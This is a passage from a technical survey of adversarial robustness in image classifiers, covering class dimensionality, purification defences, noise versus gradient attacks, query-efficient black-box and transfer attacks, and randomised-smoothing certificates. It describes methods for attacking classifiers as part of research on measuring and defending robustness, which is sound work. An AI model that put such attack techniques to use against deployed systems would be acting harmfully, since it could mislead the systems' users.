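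The amount of data that counts as "enough" can be very large, and it rises with m. On Gaussian data with up to a billion points, the required step was mostly below the theoretical fraction at low and moderate dimensions, but exceeded it above about 100 dimensions. Amsaleg and colleagues also tested 10,000 queries against a billion real image descriptors (short numerical summaries of image patches), and only 22 needed a larger step than the theorem predicts. On features extracted by deep networks from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the required step also fell as the local dimensionality rose, though less steeply than in the theorem. Amsaleg and colleagues conjecture that the trend extends to deep networks themselves, but their proof covers only nearest neighbours. A later version, *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (2021), applies the argument to retrieval.

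### The inputs that a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the dimension of a network's classes instead of that of the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly move it along the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

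For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio of these samples was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a standard network's samples had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many inputs that people would not place in it.

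They use an ellipsoid to explain why this would make a network fragile. Suppose a class fills an m-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the unit cube, and let R be the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(d − m)/6 + max(0, √(m/6) − R)².

Two random points differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The attacker has to make up that whole difference in the d − m directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, but only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface in the other m. With radii between 6 and 30 and d = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, according to Salvatore and colleagues. An approximation that treats the ellipsoid as a sphere gives about 11 for the full-dimensional case. Even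 11 is well above the squared length of an attack with the usual limit of 8/255, which is at most about 3. The model therefore shows that the distance falls as the ellipsoid's dimension rises, but it does not account for attacks that small.

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional classes. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and found a clear negative correlation between robustness and dimension. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from the starting noise to the class rose from near zero to about 600. For a few classes with ratios of roughly 80 to 300, the samples from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Nearly all the others looked like noise. However, dimension and robustness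 are only loosely related. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

### Objections to the dimension argument

A set can have full dimension and a tiny volume. In the ellipsoid formula, the expected squared distance from a random point is about 468 to a ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions, and about 510 to a 10-dimensional ball of the same radius. Dimension makes little difference unless the radii are large. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the volume of a class directly, and a set of thin threads running through the whole cube could also be close to every image while occupying almost none of the space.

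The comparison with people is also uneven, because it includes every input the network accepts but only photographs for humans. People would still see a cat after someone added faint noise to every pixel of a cat photograph, so the set of all images that people call cats also extends in all d directions. The results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, have the opposite problem. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of 0.6 between image and caption, but natural images typically reach about 0.3, so the set meant to represent a class would mostly exclude ordinary photographs of it.

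The measured dimension also depends on how the images are sampled. A million images of pure noise, before any gradient steps, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the standard network. Since that network needs only very short steps, its samples are nearly the same as the noise they started from. Starting from images of a single uniform colour, which vary in only three directions, would give a ratio near 3 if the steps were equally short. The result is good evidence that a region the network classifies as "cat" lies close to almost any noise image, but weaker evidence that this region fills the space.

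The correlation across networks has a similar weakness, because the sampling procedure is itself an attack that starts from noise. This attack takes longer to succeed on a robust network, so the samples move farther from the noise and lose more of its dimensions. The 90% threshold adds to this effect because it is well above the 60–70% probability that robust networks usually give correctly classified test images, whereas standard networks often exceed 95% on ordinary images. A more direct test would lower the dimension of a network's classes and measure whether robustness improves.

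### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

An off-manifold adversarial example is an input that ordinary data would not contain, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added. An on-manifold example could have occurred naturally, such as a photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a larger gap between d and the intrinsic dimension does not affect accuracy on ordinary data but makes a normally trained network easier to fool with perturbations in directions that leave the data.

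High codimension can't fully explain adversarial examples, because some of them lie on the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that found such examples, and the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on concentric spheres were also on the manifold. An on-manifold error is an ordinary mistake that random testing missed, so a model that generalises better should make fewer of them. Off-manifold errors can persist even if the model makes no errors on the manifold.

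The CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues, described earlier, suggest how much each kind matters. To fool an ordinary network, an attacker restricted to generated images needed a change about 30 times as large as an unrestricted attacker did. After adversarial training, the unrestricted attacker needed a change ten times as large as before, but the restricted attacker needed one only 1.4 times as large. In that comparison, adversarial training mostly repaired weaknesses off the manifold.

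### Moving inputs back toward the data

If most attacks leave the data, a defender can try to undo them before classifying the input. The simplest method keeps only the first few principal components. In the example with two sheets, this removes the unused coordinates and restores the full distance of 1 to the boundary. For a 3,072-coordinate image, keeping 100 components would cut a random change to about 18% of its length. But an attacker who knows which components the defender keeps can put the entire change into them. Keeping fewer components gives the attacker fewer directions to use, but it also removes detail that the classifier needs.

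Diffusion purification replaces this flat projection with a model of what images look like. A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise a little at a time. The defender adds random noise to the input to mask the attacker's change, uses the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), these purifiers rarely recover the original image and mostly suppress or redirect the attacker's change.

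The robustness of these defences is hard to measure because their output differs from run to run and a white-box attacker has to compute gradients through every denoising step. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, overestimated the robustness of diffusion purification because it could not use the gradients well. Averaging gradients over many random runs gives a stronger attack.

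Stronger tests require a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a diffusion purifier failed because it relied on a substitute network that did not capture the purifier's randomness. A second attack took 100 gradient steps against a weaker version with nine denoising steps and reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. It ran on two data-centre GPUs for two days, at 16 images per GPU per day, so the estimate rests on about 64 images. The computation required may deter some attackers, but it also makes it difficult for defenders to check their own systems.

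Methods of cleaning an input that need less computation have done badly against attackers who plan for them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on images of web-shop pages. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added random noise. When the attacker did know, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively.

Adversarial training was still the dominant defence in 2026, according to Salvatore and colleagues. Some of the leading networks on RobustBench also use diffusion models to generate additional training images. Because the diffusion model is used only before deployment, an attacker faces an ordinary network whose gradients are easy to compute, which makes its robustness easier to measure.

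## How hard the harmful direction is to find

Random noise barely moves an input along any one direction, so a network can withstand it even when an error lies very close to the input. Random testing therefore tends to overstate a model's security. An attacker who has to search at random will also have trouble finding the error, so the danger it poses depends partly on how much the attacker can learn about its direction.

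### Noise against a chosen step

Suppose a flat decision boundary lies 0.5 from an image of 224 by 224 pixels, for which d is 150,528. Noise of length 10 typically moves the image only about 10/√d, or 0.026, toward the boundary or away from it, so a crossing would be a deviation of more than 19 standard deviations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that the probability of a crossing is at most

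½ · (1 − b²/r²)^(d/2),

where b is the distance to the boundary and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius r. In this example the bound is below 10^(−80). A chosen step of length 0.5 reaches the boundary every time.

With the same two lengths and d = 3,072, the probability is about 0.3%, so at least one of a few thousand random trials would almost certainly cross the boundary. The probability falls as d grows because the length of the noise stays fixed. If the noise instead has a fixed standard deviation σ in each coordinate, its length grows like σ√d, it moves the image by about σ along any given direction, and the chance of a crossing doesn't depend on d.

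Sutton and colleagues extended the argument to a whole classification task. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1, and a flat boundary runs midway between the centres. Suppose the centres are 0.1 apart and the dimension d is 10,000. The overlap contains almost none of the balls' volume, even though the centres are so close, and the classifier is wrong on only about 3 points in 10 million. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change the classifier's answer on all but about 3 points in 10 million. Under random noise of length 0.5, five times the attacker's budget, the classifier is wrong on only about 4 points in a million.

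This gap between noise and attack depends on a margin between the classes. If the classes are the two halves of a single ball, a typical point lies only about 1/√d from the boundary, which is about as far as noise of length 1 moves it perpendicular to the boundary. Such noise changes the answer a quarter of the time at any d, so random testing quickly reveals the weakness.

### Trained networks under noise and attack

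Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into two-class tasks and trained a network on each. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They moved each image along the gradient of the loss until the network's answer changed or the image had moved a distance of 5. For each image whose answer changed, they then tried 2,000 random changes, scaled to a multiple of the distance that had changed the answer. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if at least one of the 2,000 changed the answer.

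The table gives results on test images, using the median task for the first three data sets. The shares in the noise columns are out of the images on which the gradient step had fooled the model.

| Images | d | Fooled by a gradient step | Noise, 2 times the length | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
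| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Random noise was a poor way to find errors, especially on the largest images, but it worked far better than the theorem for a flat boundary predicts. At d = 3,072 and ten times the length of the gradient step, the theorem gives each random change less than a one in ten million chance of causing an error. Noise probably did better partly because the gradient attack followed a single straight line, so the nearest error was often closer than the recorded distance. For one photograph of a cat, the gradient step needed a length of 1.94, yet the network misclassified 83 of 2,000 noisy copies at ten times that length. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would put it only about 0.6 from the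 photograph.

### Estimating distance from errors in noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), makes this kind of inference systematic. If the boundary is flat and a network misclassifies a share μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the nearest error is at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

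An error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error 0.23 away from the input. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17. In 3,072 dimensions, its typical length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error.

Ford and colleagues compared this formula with real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are no nearer than expected from the networks' performance in noise. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

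This fits the results of Sutton and colleagues, who used noise at most ten times as long as the attack. To cause errors 1% of the time when the boundary is flat, noise has to be 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary at d = 3,072, and 167 times at d = 150,528. A tester who uses noise that strong can estimate the distance, but only by assuming that the boundary stays flat over a much greater range.

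An error rate for one wrong class can also overstate the distance to the nearest error, because an error in another class may be closer. An ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which implies an error about 0.25 away from the original. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.19, and an attack that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024.

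Gaussian noise around a photograph is concentrated by construction, so the isoperimetric argument applies to the noisy copies even though photographs themselves may not be concentrated. The resulting theorem shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, without assuming that the boundary is flat. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were close to this limit. The theorem does not rule out that the original photograph is much farther from any error than its noisy copies are.

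Measuring accuracy in noise is a useful check on defences because it requires no attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had blocked attacks by making gradients useless, and none improved accuracy in noise. The check can be wrong, since an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but was no more accurate in noise.

### Training on noise

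In experiments by Sutton and colleagues, training on noisy images did not reliably move errors farther from the original images, as it might if errors in noise and nearby errors are linked. They added noise to CIFAR-10 training images, changing each coordinate by up to 1, the full pixel range, at the strongest setting. Averaged over nine two-class tasks, the strongest noise reduced test accuracy from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of images on which a gradient step could fool the classifier stayed at 90%. The average length of a successful attack fell from 0.91 to 0.51 with the faintest noise and rose to 1.01 with the strongest.

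Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately improved robustness, though less than adversarial training did. The studies may disagree partly because they measured robustness differently. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any step up to a length of 5 fooled the network, so a modest increase in the distance to the boundary would hardly change their count. Ford and colleagues measured robustness to much smaller changes. They also varied the strength of the noise from image to image, so their networks still trained on some nearly clean images.

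The amount of data may also matter. One of Ford and colleagues' networks correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, approximated training on unlimited data in an artificial visual task. In this setting, confining the attacker to the data manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images difficult.

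### Being right on almost all changes

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a weaker goal than resisting every change within the budget. A model is probabilistically robust at an input if it gives the right answer on all but a small share τ of random changes, drawn from a chosen distribution such as the uniform distribution over the ball of radius ε. With τ = 0, this is almost the same as ordinary robustness, which allows no exceptions.

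Robey and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. They compared the lowest error that a linear classifier can achieve under this definition with the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. The difference shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed τ above zero, but does not shrink for τ = 0.

The reason is again that noise barely moves along any one direction. To resist every change, a point has to be at least ε from the boundary. To resist 99% of them, it needs a distance of only about 2.33ε/√d. If the classes are equally common, the means are at a distance of 2 from the boundary and ε is 1, the lowest error rates are:

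| d | Unaltered inputs | Wrong on more than 1% of changes | Wrong on any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| 3,072 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 15.9% |
| 150,528 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The same classifier achieves all of these figures because, when the classes are equally common, the best boundary is midway between the means under each definition. The extra error from random noise vanishes because random changes of a fixed length become harmless as d grows, but an attacker who knows μ can still fool the classifier on as many inputs as before. This result depends on limiting the noise's Euclidean length. If the noise may instead change every coordinate by a fixed amount, it moves a point equally far toward the boundary at every d, and the extra error no longer vanishes.

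On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 in each coordinate, Robey and colleagues trained a network on the most harmful of the random changes they drew for each image. The network classified 88.6% of test images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, compared with 82.3% for a standard adversarially trained network. Under a gradient attack, Robey and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained network.

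*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks and reached a different ranking, in which adversarial training usually gave the best probabilistic robustness as well. Its robustness scores cover only images that the network classified correctly before they were altered. Multiplying these scores by accuracy on unaltered images gives an approximate share of all test images. The fourth column shows this share for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, with changes of up to 0.03 in each coordinate.

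| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Right on 99% of changes, of images first classified correctly | Same, of all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82% | 46.3% |

Counting mistakes on unaltered images therefore puts the noise-trained network ahead of the adversarially trained one, which otherwise leads. The adversarially trained network held up better against noise stronger than any used in training. With noise of 0.12 per coordinate, it correctly classified 94.9% of randomly altered versions of images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 70.5% for the noise-trained network.

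Probabilistic robustness suits accidental faults, such as sensor noise or transmission errors, provided that the assumed distribution resembles the real one. It is a weak guarantee against an attacker, even one who knows nothing about the model and can only submit random variants. If τ, the allowed probability of error, is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 variants may have as much as a 63% chance of success. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 tries would require a τ of about 1 in 100,000. A tester would need about 300,000 random trials without an error to confirm that figure for a single input with 95% confidence. An attacker who can compute or estimate gradients does not have to rely on random trials.

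### What the direction costs in queries

A white-box attacker obtains all d partial derivatives of the loss in one backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate a partial derivative by changing one coordinate slightly and observing the change in the score. Doing this for every coordinate takes one query for the original image and d for the altered ones. For a 224 by 224 RGB image, that is 150,529 queries.

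But the attacker does not need the whole gradient. Suppose the attacker picks k random perpendicular directions, measures the slope of the score along each, and moves in the best combination of them. This takes k + 1 queries. The gradient's projection onto the space spanned by these directions is typically √(k/d) times as long as the full gradient, so the step to a flat boundary must be √(d/k) times as long as the shortest possible step. The table assumes that d = 150,528 and that the shortest distance to the boundary is 0.5.

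| Directions measured | Length of step needed | Typical change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.4 | 12.8/255 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 4.0/255 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.3/255 |
| 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.3/255 |

With 1,000 directions, less than 1% of the total, the step is 12 times as long as it needs to be, but the change to each coordinate is still faint. The typical change per coordinate is 0.5/√k, which does not depend on d. So if the distance to the boundary stays the same as images grow, an attacker with a fixed budget per coordinate needs no more queries for a large image than for a small one. High dimension protects the model from a black-box attacker only if the attacker has a fixed Euclidean budget, in which case the number of queries needed is proportional to d.

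This calculation assumes exact scores and a flat boundary. A model that returns only its chosen class gives much less information per query, because a slight change to an ordinary image almost never alters the class. The attacker can start from an input the model already gets wrong, move it toward the original image until the class is about to change, and probe the boundary there with small random changes.

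Measured query counts are far below d. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) cites a 2019 attack that changed as few as 1,665 random coordinates of ImageNet images, about 1% of the total, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. For images of this size, the figure cited earlier from Vassilev and colleagues of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent attacks would be less than 1% of d.

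### Attacks confined to a subspace

Dohmatob and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often an attacker can succeed when every change must lie in a subspace of k dimensions. They studied two-class classifiers and counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction. For a linear classifier and Gaussian inputs, their bound gives a 68% success rate with k = √d and a step of length d^(1/4). At d = 150,528, that means 388 random directions and a step of 19.7, about 5% of the length of a typical input. Without the restriction, a step of length 1 would achieve the same rate.

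Their bound for nonlinear classifiers has the same form with corrections for a gradient that varies. Write m(x) for the score at x divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary. The average success rate with a budget of ε is at least

P(m(x) ≤ (a − θ/β) · ε) − s − t,

where:

- a is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, or more, except with probability s;
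- β is the least length of the gradient, except on a share t of inputs;
- θ is the most that the gradient can change within the attacker's reach.

The bound is useful only if a exceeds θ/β. With 388 random directions out of 150,528, a is about 0.05, so the gradient must change by less than about 5% of its length over the whole step, which is a severe condition for a trained network. Dohmatob and colleagues derive guarantees for networks with random hidden weights, but these assume that the subspace contains a fixed share of the gradient. They have no theorem for fully trained networks outside the lazy regime. In their experiments on trained networks, including one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 8s, attacks in random subspaces succeeded at least as often as the formula predicted.

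An attacker can do better by choosing the subspace. Gradients at different images often point in similar directions, and the principal components of a collection of gradients identify the directions they share. Dohmatob and colleagues computed gradients at 1,000 examples and found that the first component was much stronger than the rest. When they used that single direction for every test image, the success rate rose quickly with the budget. Other attackers have searched only among smooth patterns, which vary slowly across the image.

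When one change works on many inputs, the attacker can search for it once and reuse it. Sutton and colleagues proved that, in the model with two balls, such reuse becomes easier as the dimension d grows. At d = 3,072, if the points are uniform in each ball and a change pushes one of them 0.1 past the boundary, the same change has at least a 96% probability of fooling the classifier on another random point of the same class.

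### Transfer from another model

An attacker who transfers an image from a substitute model to the target uses only one query per attempt. Success depends on how closely the two models' gradients align. If the boundary is roughly flat and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is c, the attacker needs a step about 1/c times as long as with the target's own gradient.

A cosine of 0.1 makes the step ten times as long, but it is far higher than the typical cosine of a random direction, which is only 0.003 at d = 150,528. The attacker would need to measure slopes along c²d random directions, or about 1,500, to do as well as the substitute. At d = 3,072, matching the same cosine would take only about 31 queries. A moderately similar substitute therefore saves more queries on larger images.

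According to Dohmatob and colleagues, several attacks use an independently trained substitute network to choose a promising subspace and then query the target only within it. The substitute only has to narrow the search, and its errors are corrected by the target's answers.

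## Proved guarantees: randomised smoothing and input dimension

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy, while certificates provide a lower limit. A certificate is a proof that a model's answer does not change within a given distance of an input, called the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. A model that confidently misclassifies an image stays wrong throughout the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is correct and provably unchanged within a given radius.

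For an ordinary ReLU network, deciding whether any change within a given distance alters the answer is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the network with a vote that is easier to analyse. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that smoothing's guarantees cover additive changes but not cropping or rotation.

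### A vote over noisy copies

The defender starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and makes many copies of the input. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Write s for the vote share, the probability that a noisy copy receives this label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if s is above one half, no change of Euclidean length less than

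R = σ · Φ⁻¹(s)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, the inverse of Φ. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size.

To prove it, fix a change δ. The noisy copies of the altered input form the same Gaussian cloud as before, shifted by δ. The defender knows only that the base classifier gives the label to a share s of the original cloud, and has to allow for the classifier that gives it to as little as possible of the shifted one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, this worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(s) from the original input. The shift moves the cloud toward that boundary and leaves the label with a share of

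Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half exactly when δ is shorter than R.

Ford and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but their estimate assumes a flat boundary. In smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed distance for the vote, though not for the base network. The vote share s alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change to the input, there is a base classifier with the same vote share for which the change alters the winning class.

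The defender has to estimate s by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy receives the same label, this procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while classifying one without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds.

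The certificates were fairly close to the true limits. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they changed its answer on 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% within twice the radius. They also note that, even within the certified radius, an attacker can make the vote so close that the classifier abstains.

### From Euclidean length to change per coordinate

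If σ is 0.5 and the vote share is 99%, the normal quantile is 2.33 and the certified Euclidean radius R is about 1.16 for any input dimension d. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√d, so the certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget of R/√d. This is about 5.3/255 for an image with d = 3,072 and 0.76/255 for one with d = 150,528, which is less than one brightness step per coordinate.

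*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) proves that a broad class of noise distributions has the same problem. The theorem assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution, with mean zero and variance σ². It covers the ℓq norms, (|v₁|^q + … + |v_d|^q)^(1/q), which approach the ℓ∞ norm as q grows. For q above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q) as the input dimension d grows.

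To see where this rate comes from, suppose the base classifier's label depends only on the average of the coordinates. Averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√d, so an attacker can overturn the vote by shifting every coordinate by a small multiple of σ/√d. With a vote share of 99%, that multiple is 2.33 for Gaussian noise and at most 9.95 for any symmetric noise with the same variance. The ℓq norm of the shift is d^(1/q) times the shift in each coordinate, which gives the rate in the theorem. The defender may be using a much better classifier, but a certificate based only on the vote share must also hold for this one. The theorem therefore limits what smoothing can prove for a fixed σ.

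### A bound with a factor of 1/√d

For the ℓ2 norm, the exponent in that theorem is zero. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, proved a separate limit for this case. They assume only that the noise distribution is continuous and symmetric about the origin, so the noise in different coordinates need not be independent. Let B(s) be the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a share s of the noise. Then the certified radius is less than

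(5/√d) · B(s / (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)).

This bound implies that the certified radius shrinks like 1/√d only if B stays fixed as d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the bound to describe the radius as shrinking at that rate, but for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, B is close to σ√d and the two factors of √d cancel. In the example above, the bound is 2.57 at d = 3,072 and 2.51 at d = 150,528, while the certified radius is 1.16 for both values of d.

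In their plot of the falling radius, Wu and colleagues set σ to 1/√d, which keeps the total length of the noise near 1. The radius then falls at the same rate by the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(s) alone. But their bound shows, for a much wider range of noise, that a defender must add noise far longer than the changes it protects against.

### Whether larger images tolerate more noise

The outcome then depends on whether σ can rise with d. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can, because the same amount of noise obscures a higher-resolution image less. In their example, with noise of σ = 0.5 added, a hummingbird was easy to recognise at 224 pixels a side but not at 56.

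They also give a proof, using the same block averaging as Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about copied pixels. When the sides of an image double, averaging each 2 by 2 block halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the defender can double σ without changing any vote share. The certified radius and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. Enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels a side would allow σ = 3.5 and a radius of 8.1, still equivalent to 5.3/255 in ℓ∞.

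The two results are compatible because Kumar and colleagues hold σ fixed, while Cohen and colleagues let it grow. However, a network that relies on the larger image's extra detail, which averaging discards, may tolerate less noise. As a rough check, the table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ they tried.

| Euclidean radius | CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | ImageNet, d = 150,528 |
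|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 29% |
| 3.0 | not given | 12% |

At equal Euclidean radii, certified accuracy was higher on ImageNet's larger images than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. But the radius on ImageNet would have to be seven times as large to cover the same change per coordinate. On that basis, the 43% at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 compares with at most 12% at 3.5 on ImageNet, since certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius and was 12% at 3.0. Larger images thus seem to tolerate more noise, but not seven times as much. The comparison is loose because the data sets differ in more than size and Cohen and colleagues tried no σ above 1. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked the same pictures at several sizes and found a similar intermediate result for the most robust networks.

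Stronger noise also lowers accuracy, and much more for some classes than for others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) raised σ from 0.12 to 1 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 93% to 73% on the best class and from 68% to 21% on the worst. They attribute this to voting, which shrinks the region assigned to a class when that region is bounded. At d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, almost all noise vectors have a length between 26 and 29. If the base classifier assigns a class only to a ball of radius 26, that class receives almost no votes even at the centre of the ball.

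The defender therefore has to train the base classifier on noisy images. When Mohapatra and colleagues used σ = 0.5 to smooth a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, its accuracy was zero on at least three quarters of the classes. Training with noise helped, but beyond a certain noise level the gain in radius no longer made up for the errors. The average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero, peaked at about 0.5 and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.

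### Noise that depends on the input

Randomised smoothing uses a single σ for every image, and Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that σ can vary very little between images when the input dimension is high. Varying it more would allow faint noise near the decision boundary, where accuracy suffers most, and strong noise far from it, where large radii are possible.

When the input dimension d is large, the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies between samples. At d = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9, and the two ranges barely overlap. A base classifier could give one label to points about 27.7 from an image and another label to points about 24.9 from it. The first label would win nearly every vote at σ = 0.5 and almost none at σ = 0.45, even for the same image. A vote at one input therefore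 gives no guarantee about a neighbour smoothed with a noticeably different σ, however close it is.

Let σ₀ be the noise level at the input that the defender wants to certify and σ₁ a lower level at a nearby input. Súkeník and colleagues proved that certification is impossible if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − s)/d)).

A sharper version of the theorem gives these minimum ratios for a vote share of 99.9%:

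| Images | d | Smallest usable σ₁/σ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet, 256 by 256 pixels | 196,608 | 0.994 |

If σ is 0.5 for an ImageNet photograph, it must be at least 0.497 for every input within the certified radius. Even these ratios are optimistic because they apply at a distance of zero, and a useful radius requires the values of σ to be closer. Larger images are farther apart, so σ has more distance over which to change, but they also need stronger noise, which tightens the limit on how fast σ can change. Súkeník and colleagues combine these effects and conclude that the permitted relative difference in σ between two random test images shrinks like 1/√d.

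They derived valid certificates for noise that varies slowly enough and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the method eased some problems of ordinary smoothing. Several earlier methods had varied the noise but still used the formula for constant σ, so their certificates were unproven. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to more recent methods, since the proof requires the original and altered inputs to have the same noise distribution.

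### Smaller images, projections and second samples

Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the dimension by splitting each image into two smaller ones, dividing the pixels of each 2 by 2 block between them. A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the class with the highest combined vote share wins. If the winning class has a share s in both halves, the certified radius is

√2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(s).

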